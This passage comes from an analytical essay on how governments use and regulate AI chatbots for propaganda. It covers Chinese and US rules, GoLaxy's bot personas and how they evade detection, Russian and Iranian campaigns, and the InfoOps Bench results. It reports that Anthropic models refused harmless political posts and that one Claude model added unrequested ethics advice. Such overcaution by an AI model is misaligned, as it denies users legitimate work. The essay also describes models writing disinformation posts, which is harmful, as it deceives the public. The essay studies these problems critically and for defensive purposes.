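When the question was in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. Citations to hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't be the main explanation. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely told the voter that a source belonged to a state.

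### China's rules for developers

China gives orders directly to developers. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites subversion, damages the country's image, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads harmful falsehoods. A 2024 technical standard has developers test their models on a list of questions that the models should refuse to answer, and the models must refuse at least 95% of the time.

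The government's stated reasons are to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights while the technology develops. These reasons have some merit. A chatbot that invented an earthquake warning could cause a panic, and many democracies also forbid incitement to ethnic hatred. The measures are public, so developers and citizens can read the general rules.

The main objection to the rule is that a true report can damage a country's image. If officials hid the deaths at the dam, a chatbot helps citizens by mentioning them, but the rule gives its developer a reason to prevent that. Citizens can't judge their government if it decides which of its failures they may ask about. A smooth answer that leaves out the deaths hides them better than a refusal, which may make a person suspicious.

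Chinese-made models treat criticism of China differently. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 17 models to write social media posts. With one exception, the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often when asked for a factually grounded criticism of China than for a comparable harmless claim. The exception, GLM 5.2, suggests that a Chinese developer can avoid this. Messing also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models, in English as well as Chinese. Neither test can separate the effects of government rules, training data and a company's own caution. Whatever the cause, foreigners who use these models also get the slant, even though the rules cover only services in China.

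### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump used the government's buying power instead. His July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. First, models must be truthful when asked for facts and admit uncertainty. Second, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

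Trump's stated reason for the order is that built-in ideology makes models less accurate. The order gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The complaint had a real basis, since Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. A government may also reasonably refuse to pay for a tool that gives its staff wrong answers. The order is much narrower than China's measures, because it advises against regulating private AI in general and lets vendors comply by disclosing the instructions they give the model.

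Critics can fairly object that the order demands neutrality but its only example of dogma, DEI, comes from one side. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but it is unclear whether a model "incorporates" a concept by endorsing it or merely by explaining the evidence for it. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject. Defenders can reply that DEI is only an example and that the principle also forbids conservative bias. That is a correct reading of the text, but the officials who enforce the order answer to the president who chose the example.

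The order could also affect people who never deal with the government, because a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the model that satisfies federal buyers than to maintain two versions. Hickok (2026) criticizes the White House budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Stricter outside testing might catch more bias, but officials who ran the tests would have more power to decide what counts as bias.

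Later contract rules differ by agency. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped the ban on partisan judgments from its standard clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers accurate. But the agency may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's 20 October memorandum gives buyers template contract language and calls compliance mandatory.

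The order does little to restrain influence operations. Its truth principle covers a model's answers to users who want facts, not posts that an officer tells the model to write for foreign audiences. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

### Why a trusted assistant may be worse than a propaganda site

A reader of a propaganda site can look up its owner or notice that every story takes the same side, but a chatbot blends many sources into one answer in its own neutral tone. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering, because the state's words reach readers without being attributed to the state.

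People also use chatbots to check what they read elsewhere. Some X users asked Grok about posts that had an American sponsor, and Grok never identified the sponsor. If a government has influenced both the post and the chatbot, readers who check the post will end up more confident of a falsehood than readers who don't. Journalists will find this hard to expose because chatbot answers are private and vary between users, whereas anyone can archive a website's pages.

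The danger is easy to overstate. A chatbot that quietly argued about basic income for eight weeks barely changed people's opinions. But that experiment measured views on a policy, and its result may not apply to the student who asks about the dam, who has no opinion to defend and may never look for a second source.

### Rules for government requests

A ban on secret instructions would deal with the cases that are hardest to detect. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up South Africa's racial politics because of a change that xAI called unauthorised. Users noticed because the subject was out of place, but they probably would not have noticed if Grok had been instructed to leave out one fact.

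But openness is not enough, since China publishes its measures and a government could openly order chatbots to deny the deaths at the dam. A government should also not require a chatbot to state a falsehood or conceal true information about the government's own conduct. This rule would forbid China from applying its protection of the national image to officials' failures, but it would allow the ban on ethnic hatred. It would also allow most of the American order, provided that officials let models describe the evidence on disputed concepts.

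Governments should publish every request they make to a developer about the answers it gives the public. A useful record would give the agency, the date, the wording of the request and what the developer did. The developer should publish its own record, so that a request one side leaves out, such as one made by phone, can be found in the other's. American propaganda law is a poor substitute because it restricts the spending of public money, and an official who asks a company for a favour may not spend any.

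Some requests need partial secrecy. If an agency finds a question that gets a model to produce instructions for making a nerve agent, it should disclose that it asked for a fix but withhold the question. A court that orders a company to stop repeating a libel can withhold the victim's name. Neither exception should cover politics, and any delay in disclosure beyond a few weeks should require an independent judge's approval.

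A register can't record pressure that nobody puts into words, and a company that could lose its contract at any time may guess what officials want. Publishing the government's tests, the results and the reasons for each suspension would help, because outsiders could then see whether models that criticised the president failed more often. Conditions of purchase should apply only to the copy the government buys. If a ministry offers that copy to the public, users should be able to read the copy's instructions.

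### Where ordinary publishing ends

Governments have always published material hoping that others will repeat it, and chatbots would be worse without that material. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence what models say about vaccine schedules, which is what a parent would want. A statistics office may make its tables easy for search tools to read, and a state broadcaster may keep its articles free.

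Publishing becomes seeding when the government disguises the source or invents the facts. Posting one ministry report on fifty supposedly independent sites is deceptive even if the report is true, because it makes a single claim look independently confirmed. Hiding instructions to models in text that people can't see is also deceptive. Publishing many signed, accurate articles is harder to judge. It may crowd out critics, but a rule against it would require an official to decide how much a government may publish, and developers can deal with repetition by giving copies less weight.

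Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. A government that sends developers a list of such sites is asking them to change what their chatbots say, so it should publish the list and let site owners challenge mistakes.

The norm for chatbots should therefore forbid governments from giving developers secret instructions about political answers, ordering falsehoods or silence about their own conduct, or planting false or falsely sourced material for models to find. These should be red lines, whether the users are citizens or foreigners. They would not stop a government from influencing chatbots indirectly by censoring its newspapers. For the student asking about the dam, the best protection is a chatbot that also searches foreign reports and names the state behind any official source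 it cites.

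## The argument from what rival states do

Russia and China are unlikely to adopt the limits proposed so far, which gives democracies an obvious reason not to adopt them either. The strongest version of this argument has four premises:

1. Rival states run AI influence campaigns on a large scale.
2. These campaigns work.
3. Only a response of the same kind can counter them.
4. The benefits of such a response exceed its costs.
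5. Therefore a government should not accept strict limits on its own campaigns.

RAND's researchers hold a milder view. They think the Pentagon needs generative AI to compete with its adversaries, but they call it "a tool, not the answer". The full argument fails if any of its premises is false. A rival's campaign needs no response if nobody notices it, and it doesn't justify fake accounts if a press release can defeat it.

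### What GoLaxy built

Much of the alarm about the first premise comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official now at Vanderbilt University, got a link from a colleague to 399 pages of what appeared to be GoLaxy's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein took them to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first "very skeptical". The two later published the archive online (*The GoLaxy Documents*).

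The documents are most convincing about data collection. They include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 other American public figures and over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts. They also describe work in Hong Kong in 2020, when GoLaxy picked out thousands of people from 180,000 Twitter accounts and used fake profiles to "correct" critics of a new security law. The evidence about Taiwan's 2024 election is weaker. The two researchers' New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), says that GoLaxy "most likely supplied" information on political trends and recommended using bots, but this does not show that anyone used them.

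The GoLaxy documents describe AI personas that learn a person's values and weaknesses and adapt to them in conversation, but include no sample conversations. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese industry, reports that the fake accounts researchers identified from the documents were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing. GoLaxy had struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money.

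To avoid detection, each GoLaxy persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address and within one time zone. This makes the persona look more human but a large network more expensive to run. Ohlberg's more cautious reading fits the evidence better than the essay's description of AI propaganda as "operational, sophisticated". But she was writing in April 2026, and AI agents have improved quickly since.

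GoLaxy denied building a bot network, profiling individuals, working in Hong Kong or Taiwan, or answering to any government. While The New York Times was seeking comment, the company deleted pages from its website, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions make its denial of government ties harder to believe, but they don't show that the personas worked. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions. Companies exaggerate to win customers, and Chinese military and intelligence units rarely disclose what they buy, so outsiders can't check the claim.

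The evidence of scale is better for Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. One draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Russia also runs large operations, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network.

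The first premise is therefore true, although most of the Chinese systems that Ohlberg examined help human operators post comments rather than replace them.

### Russian and Iranian campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines". Both are a good test of the second premise because OpenAI's investigators tried to find out what happened after the messages went out.

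The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings and to fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of these stories spread so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

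The campaign's greatest success was a hoax in Peru. The operatives reported posing as an education authority and persuading schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one of these events. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had seen, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

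AI may not have contributed much. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. A forger could have deceived the schools without AI. The operatives also took credit for events they had not caused, so a government that judges a rival's power from the rival's internal reports could overestimate it.

In the Iranian campaign, seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. Another, the American site Daily Kos, lets anyone post in its community section without review. AI was more useful for the articles than for the campaign's AI-written social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence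 operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which they would have found much harder a few years earlier.

Other campaigns from 2026 reached few people. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported finding no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own accounts. OpenAI placed one campaign in the lowest category of its scale for reach because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no engagement. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake think tank with relatively small audiences. These results support what OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public in 2024, that AI doesn't solve the main problem, which is getting content in front of people in a credible way.

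Investigators can describe only the campaigns they catch, and they may miss the best ones. But even the Peruvian hoax is evidence only that a campaign got attention, not that it changed many people's beliefs. The same is true of the Russian-linked site that doubled its output with GPT-3.

### Iran's wartime satire

Iran had far greater reach with material it published openly. When President Trump demanded in an expletive-laden message that Tehran open the Strait of Hormuz, Iran replied, "We've lost the keys." Iranian officials also posted AI-made videos that parodied American films. Official Iranian accounts on X received roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days of the war, and more than thirty times as much engagement as in the previous fifty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*.

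Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to lead the US intelligence community's work against foreign influence, accepts that reaching people is not the same as persuading them. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the jokes, because people would have paid more attention to Iran's official accounts during a war whatever those accounts posted. Nobody has shown that the satire turned Americans against the war.

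In one of the videos with Lego-style figures, a plastic Trump holds a sign that reads "VICTORY!" until the camera moves and the words become "I am a loser". These videos were less open about who was behind them than the embassy jokes were. Their producer, Explosive Media, first presented itself as independent, but a representative later described the Iranian regime as "a customer". The rule on sponsorship would require a label on any video the regime paid for. It would allow the embassy jokes because they clearly came from Iran.

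The jokes Iran published openly reached hundreds of millions of screens, while the comments from its fake accounts drew almost no response. This makes Iran an awkward example for anyone defending covert campaigns.

### Four possible responses

William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, argued for the third premise in comments to The Intercept. He said that groups linked to the Chinese state had designed AI systems for "public opinion warfare" at scale, and that countering such campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses". His worry about volume is reasonable, since ten press officers couldn't keep up with a rival that posted a million comments overnight.

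But governments can respond in several ways, and only covert imitation would need an exemption from the limits.

| Response | Iran's invented journalists | The hoax in Peru | Iranian embassy jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Editors can remove the articles | Schools can cancel the events | Nothing is hidden |
| Rebuttal | Corrects false claims | The real authority can disown the request | Doesn't make a joke less funny |
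| Truthful broadcasting | Gives readers another account | Too slow to stop an event | Offers other news about the war |
| Covert imitation | Adds more invented journalists | Adds another hoax | Adds nothing that a signed joke couldn't |

Exposure is the best response to hidden campaigns because it removes the false identity that makes them credible. It can be slow. The invented journalists had been publishing for more than a year before OpenAI described them. AI could help by searching for suspicious accounts, translating posts and drafting signed rebuttals for an officer to approve. Marcellino's argument supports these uses as much as it supports bots, and he did not say that a response had to be covert.

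Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to describing such tools as defensive. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", because a government could use the same systems as its adversaries do. Her objection is strong against the Special Operations Command's request, which combined monitoring, automatic replies and messages aimed at critics, but weaker against software that only finds and translates posts. A government can reduce the risk of offensive use by buying that software separately and giving it no accounts to post from.

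Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, doubts that copying rival states would work. He said that Russia's AI program for influence operations "is not very good" and that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". His claim about AI seems too sweeping, since the experiments on persuasive chats suggest that AI can be very persuasive once someone agrees to talk. It fits fake accounts better, because most people ignore them.

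Imitating rival states could also make the original harm worse. Ohlberg notes that even simple bot networks can censor by flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment or reporting a critic's posts in bulk. If protesters already can't find each other's messages among 10,000 Chinese comments, adding 10,000 American comments would make those messages even harder to find.

Goldstein and Benson, who warned about GoLaxy, called for researchers to map foreign campaigns, for the Pentagon to disrupt the campaigns' infrastructure, for the FBI to help platforms find fake accounts, and for better detection of AI-made content. They did not ask for the United States to run fake personas of its own. These measures are compatible with strict limits on what a government tells the public.

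The third premise is most plausible where people distrust the United States and have few independent reporters, because they may ignore a signed American rebuttal. A government that gives up fake accounts will lose some arguments there. But it can give its evidence to a local authority that people trust more, and the record of American fake accounts suggests that it would have won few arguments by using them.

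The limits already allow armies at war to use ruses against enemy soldiers. Andrew Lohn, a former director for emerging technology on the National Security Council, told The Intercept he would be less concerned if foreign soldiers were wrong about when and where a raid was coming.

### What imitation costs

Brooking also warned that American campaigns can be "deeply embarrassing or counterproductive" when the public learns about them. The damage is greater for a government that condemns such methods in others, because its own campaigns help rivals justify theirs. Chinese analysts who favour interfering in foreign elections through social media have defended it as a response to American use of the same methods, so each government can cite the other's campaigns as a reason to run its own.

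Foreigners can post on open societies' platforms, while China blocks most of those platforms at home. This is often described as a disadvantage for open societies. It is a reason for better defences, but it weakens the case for imitation because American fake accounts would have trouble reaching people in China. Attackers also face obstacles on open platforms. GoLaxy's documents call Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments", where companies hunt for fake accounts and the Chinese state can't delete replies.

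Closed states are also more vulnerable to true information. In 2009, GoLaxy advertised its monitoring system by citing the Sanlu scandal, in which a Chinese company had sold contaminated milk powder. The Communist Party treats public anger over such events as a threat to its rule and pays companies to help contain it. Accurate foreign reporting on unsafe milk may therefore worry the Party more than many fake critics would.

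To illustrate how possible losses affect the choice, suppose a covert campaign gains its sponsor 2 points of influence, takes 5 from the rival, and has an even chance of exposure (all numbers here are invented). If the campaign is exposed, an open state loses 6 points, because its voters and allies hear about it, but a closed state loses only 2. The expected loss from exposure is then 3 points for the open state and 1 for the closed state.

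| | Closed state abstains | Closed state campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Open state abstains | Open 0, closed 0 | Open −5, closed +1 |
| Open state campaigns | Open −1, closed −5 | Open −6, closed −4 |

The open state does better by abstaining, and the closed state by campaigning, whatever the other does. The closed state's campaign leaves the open state worse off than if both abstained, but campaigning in return would add to the open state's losses.

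The result changes if the open state's campaign cancels some of the damage from its rival's. If it cancelled 2 of the 5 points, the open state would score −4 by responding and −5 by abstaining. The fourth premise therefore depends largely on the third. There is little evidence that fake accounts cancel each other out. When French and Russian networks encountered each other in Africa, accounts on each side accused the other side of being fake.

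### Whether restraint needs reciprocity

Some limits should hold even if no rival accepts them, because they protect people who have no control over what the rival does. For example, states that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions may not attack civilians in reprisal, even after an enemy has attacked theirs. The limits on deceiving civilians, exploiting their weaknesses and discouraging medical care should work the same way.

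Reciprocity makes more sense for limits that mainly protect governments and armies. For example, two rivals might agree not to clone the voices of each other's military commanders. If one broke the agreement, the other could reasonably resume using cloned voices against enemy forces, though not against the public.

An agreement between states is most likely to succeed if it covers a few specific acts that both sides have reason to fear. Fake ceasefires and fake orders to launch missiles are good candidates because either could cause deaths that neither government wants. Posing as a relief organisation and spreading false medical advice might also qualify. False voting instructions would be harder to include, because a government that holds no competitive elections would give up a tactic and gain little protection.

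A general treaty against disinformation would be dangerous because a government that treats unwelcome public opinion as a threat would probably want it to cover honest foreign reporting. Democracies should refuse any text that restricts true statements published under the speaker's own name, even if that means having no treaty.

### Detecting breaches

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but they have no similar way to count fake personas. Investigators did find the October 2026 campaigns, partly because the Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers would not leave that evidence with an American company.

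Proving who ordered a campaign is even harder. OpenAI linked the Russian campaign to an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group, but did not attribute it to a specific actor. The Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the company or its client. A government accused of ordering either campaign could deny it, just as GoLaxy denies working for the Chinese government.

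An agreement should therefore not depend on proving that a government ordered a campaign. It could require each state to stop prohibited campaigns run from its territory once another state supplies good evidence, such as account names and payment records. Other states could then check whether the accounts stopped posting. The operators might start again under new names, and governments would sometimes stay silent to avoid revealing how they found the accounts. But if a state repeatedly ignored well-documented complaints, that would be stronger evidence of its involvement than outsiders can usually get.

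## Limits set by AI companies

A company whose model writes posts for a state's fake personas can sometimes see the operation in progress, while an inspector from another state can't even count the personas. The company can then close the account, as OpenAI did to the Russian and Iranian operators it exposed in October 2026. According to its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also disrupted influence operations between December 2025 and August 2026 and shared intelligence with authorities where it thought that appropriate.

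The same rules formally apply to the armed forces of democracies. A PSYOP unit that signed up as an ordinary customer would soon break them, but one with a government contract might not.

### The published rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is unusually specific about influence operations. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, says the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Customers may not create fake personas or news outlets to mislead people about who is speaking, or "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence public opinion. They also may not plant articles that disguise their origin for AI systems to use as sources, or use manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions.

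OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are broader and vaguer. Customers may not use OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or impersonate others. They need OpenAI's approval for any national security use.

The companies differ most on political persuasion. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic used to have broad limits on political content, but its August 2025 *Usage policy update* replaced them with bans on deceptive uses and voter targeting. A party could therefore use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to write thousands of honest, signed campaign messages.

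The table applies both companies' general rules to a PSYOP unit with an ordinary account. Some entries are judgments about how the wording would apply.

| What the unit does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts true, signed warnings about a mercenary company | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Posts the same warnings as an invented local man | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Runs a news site that names its sponsor only on an About page | Arguable | Needs approval, and arguably deceptive |
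| Posts true, signed criticism of a candidate in a foreign election | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Profiles a journalist from private data to write messages aimed at him | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Writes a fake surrender order from an enemy commander | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The unit would break the rules by posing as a local person, even if everything it posted was true. Neither company's general rules exempt democracies. Rules written for the public can also be too strict for war, since the fake surrender order is probably a lawful ruse when used against enemy soldiers.

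### What government contracts allow

Anthropic's policy lets the company "tailor use restrictions" for a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An earlier version of its exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept the ban on disinformation campaigns. The current clause does not name any bans that government contracts must keep, so the public can't tell whether a particular agency has to follow the rules on fake personas.

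OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. Its July 2026 principles for national security work rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. The list does not include propaganda. OpenAI opposes fabricating evidence, but only in a passage about domestic surveillance, which would not cover a fake video of an atrocity abroad.

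OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the company's defence contract, which lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to three red lines on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published text does not mention propaganda, influence operations or PSYOP. Because American law has no general ban on lying to foreign civilians, the wording appears to allow a campaign like the one against Chinese vaccines. OpenAI says that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement, but this does not seem to cover PSYOP units, which are not intelligence agencies.

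OpenAI still has the technical means to refuse requests. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff work with the department. A filter could block a post about vaccines from an account posing as a Filipino, but the only use OpenAI has promised for these safeguards is to check that its three red lines aren't crossed.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language in a draft, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew that confirmation. The government blacked out the text of the corresponding section in the version signed on 27 February.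 The document is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI agreed to.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and to lead seminars on responsible AI. OpenAI's released contract has a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out. Google's released documents have no such section, but that may mean little because the government had not yet released Google's later agreement for classified networks.

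### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

The best-known dispute over company limits was about weapons and surveillance. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

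In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The judge noted that officials had kept pursuing a contract immediately afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

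On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's presence in its systems was a national security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

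Accounts of the dispute list the same two contested uses, and neither is propaganda. The Pentagon may not have objected to a ban on disinformation, or Anthropic may have already dropped that ban for the Pentagon. The appeals court summarized that Anthropic loosened its terms and kept two bans, which fits the second explanation slightly better. The released contracts are too heavily redacted to settle the question.

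The ruling still matters for propaganda, because if another company insisted on a clause against fake accounts abroad, the Pentagon could threaten it with the same designation.

### How models respond to state propaganda

A usage policy has little effect if the model will still write posts that the policy forbids. InfoOps Bench, published by Quelle and colleagues in July 2026, tests whether models will write such posts. Each week, its system collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, extracts claims that would do harm if people believed them, and samples 50 new ones. The scores exclude claims that a fact-checking model rates as true.

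The researchers asked 17 models from eight developers to write social media content supporting each claim. They used four prompts, ranging from a plain request for a post to one that told the model to act as a news influencer or campaigner. They used another model to classify whether each answer repeated the claim at full strength, exaggerated it, softened it or left it out.

| Developer | Models | Repeated or exaggerated the claim | Wrote no post |
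|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 9–13% | 44–81% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 25% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 45–54% | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 62–67% | 24–33% |
| Google | 3 | 64–78% | 15–27% |
| Meta | 1 | 67% | 15% |
| Z.ai | 1 | 76% | 13% |
| Mistral | 3 | 88–91% | Under 1% |

The last column comes closest to a refusal rate. It differs from the main score because a model can write a post that weakens the claim or leaves it out. OpenAI's models almost always wrote something, but they softened the claim in 25% to 35% of answers and hardly ever exaggerated it. The models from Mistral, a French developer that lets people download them, exaggerated the claim in more than 60% of answers. One added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original.

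How often a model repeated or exaggerated claims depended more on its developer than on its size. Mistral's smallest model did so almost as often as one nearly five times larger. The rate can also change between a developer's releases. Claude Opus 5 repeated or exaggerated 13% of claims, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

Anthropic's low scores partly reflect a general caution about political posts. When the researchers asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, Anthropic's models complied only 70% to 72% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models complied 95% to 97%. One Claude model kept adding unrequested advice about journalism ethics. A PSYOP unit writing honest, signed messages could fairly complain about this, so the Pentagon's wish for fewer refusals is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

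The benchmark includes no American or allied propaganda, so it can't show whether models would help a democracy more readily. The prompts were all in English and did not mention where the claims came from. That second omission illustrates a problem for any rule about sponsorship, because a model can't tell from a request for one post about a late port project whether the post will appear under Southern Command's name or an invented dockworker's. To enforce such a rule, the company has to watch what an account does over time.

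### Models without a supervisor

Companies cannot use accounts to monitor how people use models they have downloaded. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran small models on ordinary hardware, gave them eight political personas and had them reply to posts from 180 online discussions. He concluded that the models could maintain coherent, partisan personas, and that both small and large organisations could fully automate the production of such propaganda.

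One of the models that wrote the replies also graded them. Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, so the finding is only about producing propaganda. But the British experiments had already shown that extra training could make a small Llama model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

A government that loses access to Claude or ChatGPT can use a downloaded model instead, though it may be worse in some languages. PSYOP units have another reason to use downloaded models, because their small teams want tools that work offline and OpenAI's defence agreement covers only cloud servers.

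Olejnik argues that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns. He suggests that personas may be detectable if they stay too consistent across many conversations. He also expected covert operators to avoid company servers, where the provider could expose them. The Russian and Iranian operators who used ChatGPT evidently accepted that risk. Companies will continue to catch and ban people who value convenience over secrecy, but account bans can't be the main protection against a well-funded state.

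### Whether companies should set limits at all

A company may decline work it thinks wrong, just as a printer may turn down a leaflet. Its refusal takes effect before a message goes out, which matters for foreign audiences who cannot vote in the country targeting them and have little access to its courts. Private firms have also caught democracies running influence campaigns. In 2020 Facebook spotted the Pentagon's fake accounts, and in 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that promoted American interests.

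An AI company may see much less than Facebook did, because social media posts are public and drafts on a classified network are not. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that its view of sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". When Bloomberg News asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If he did not know that, he is unlikely to find out whether the military has used Claude to invent a dockworker.

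The main objection is that nobody elected these companies. OpenAI concedes that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticises weak safeguards, but she also told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

This objection is weaker against a refusal than against a secret exception. If Anthropic refuses to help with a covert campaign, the government can still argue for the campaign in Congress, hire somebody else or write the posts itself. But a company that privately waives its rule against fake personas helps the government deceive people, and neither those people nor voters at home can object to an exception they don't know about.

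Companies also treat states unequally. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, so it could ban a Central Asian ministry for running fake accounts while approving an American unit that does the same. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, blocked 55 of 200 requests for posts based on factual criticism of China before the requests reached its model. A company may reasonably choose which governments to serve, but it should apply the same ban on deceiving civilians to every customer, because a fake account deceives its readers whichever government runs it.

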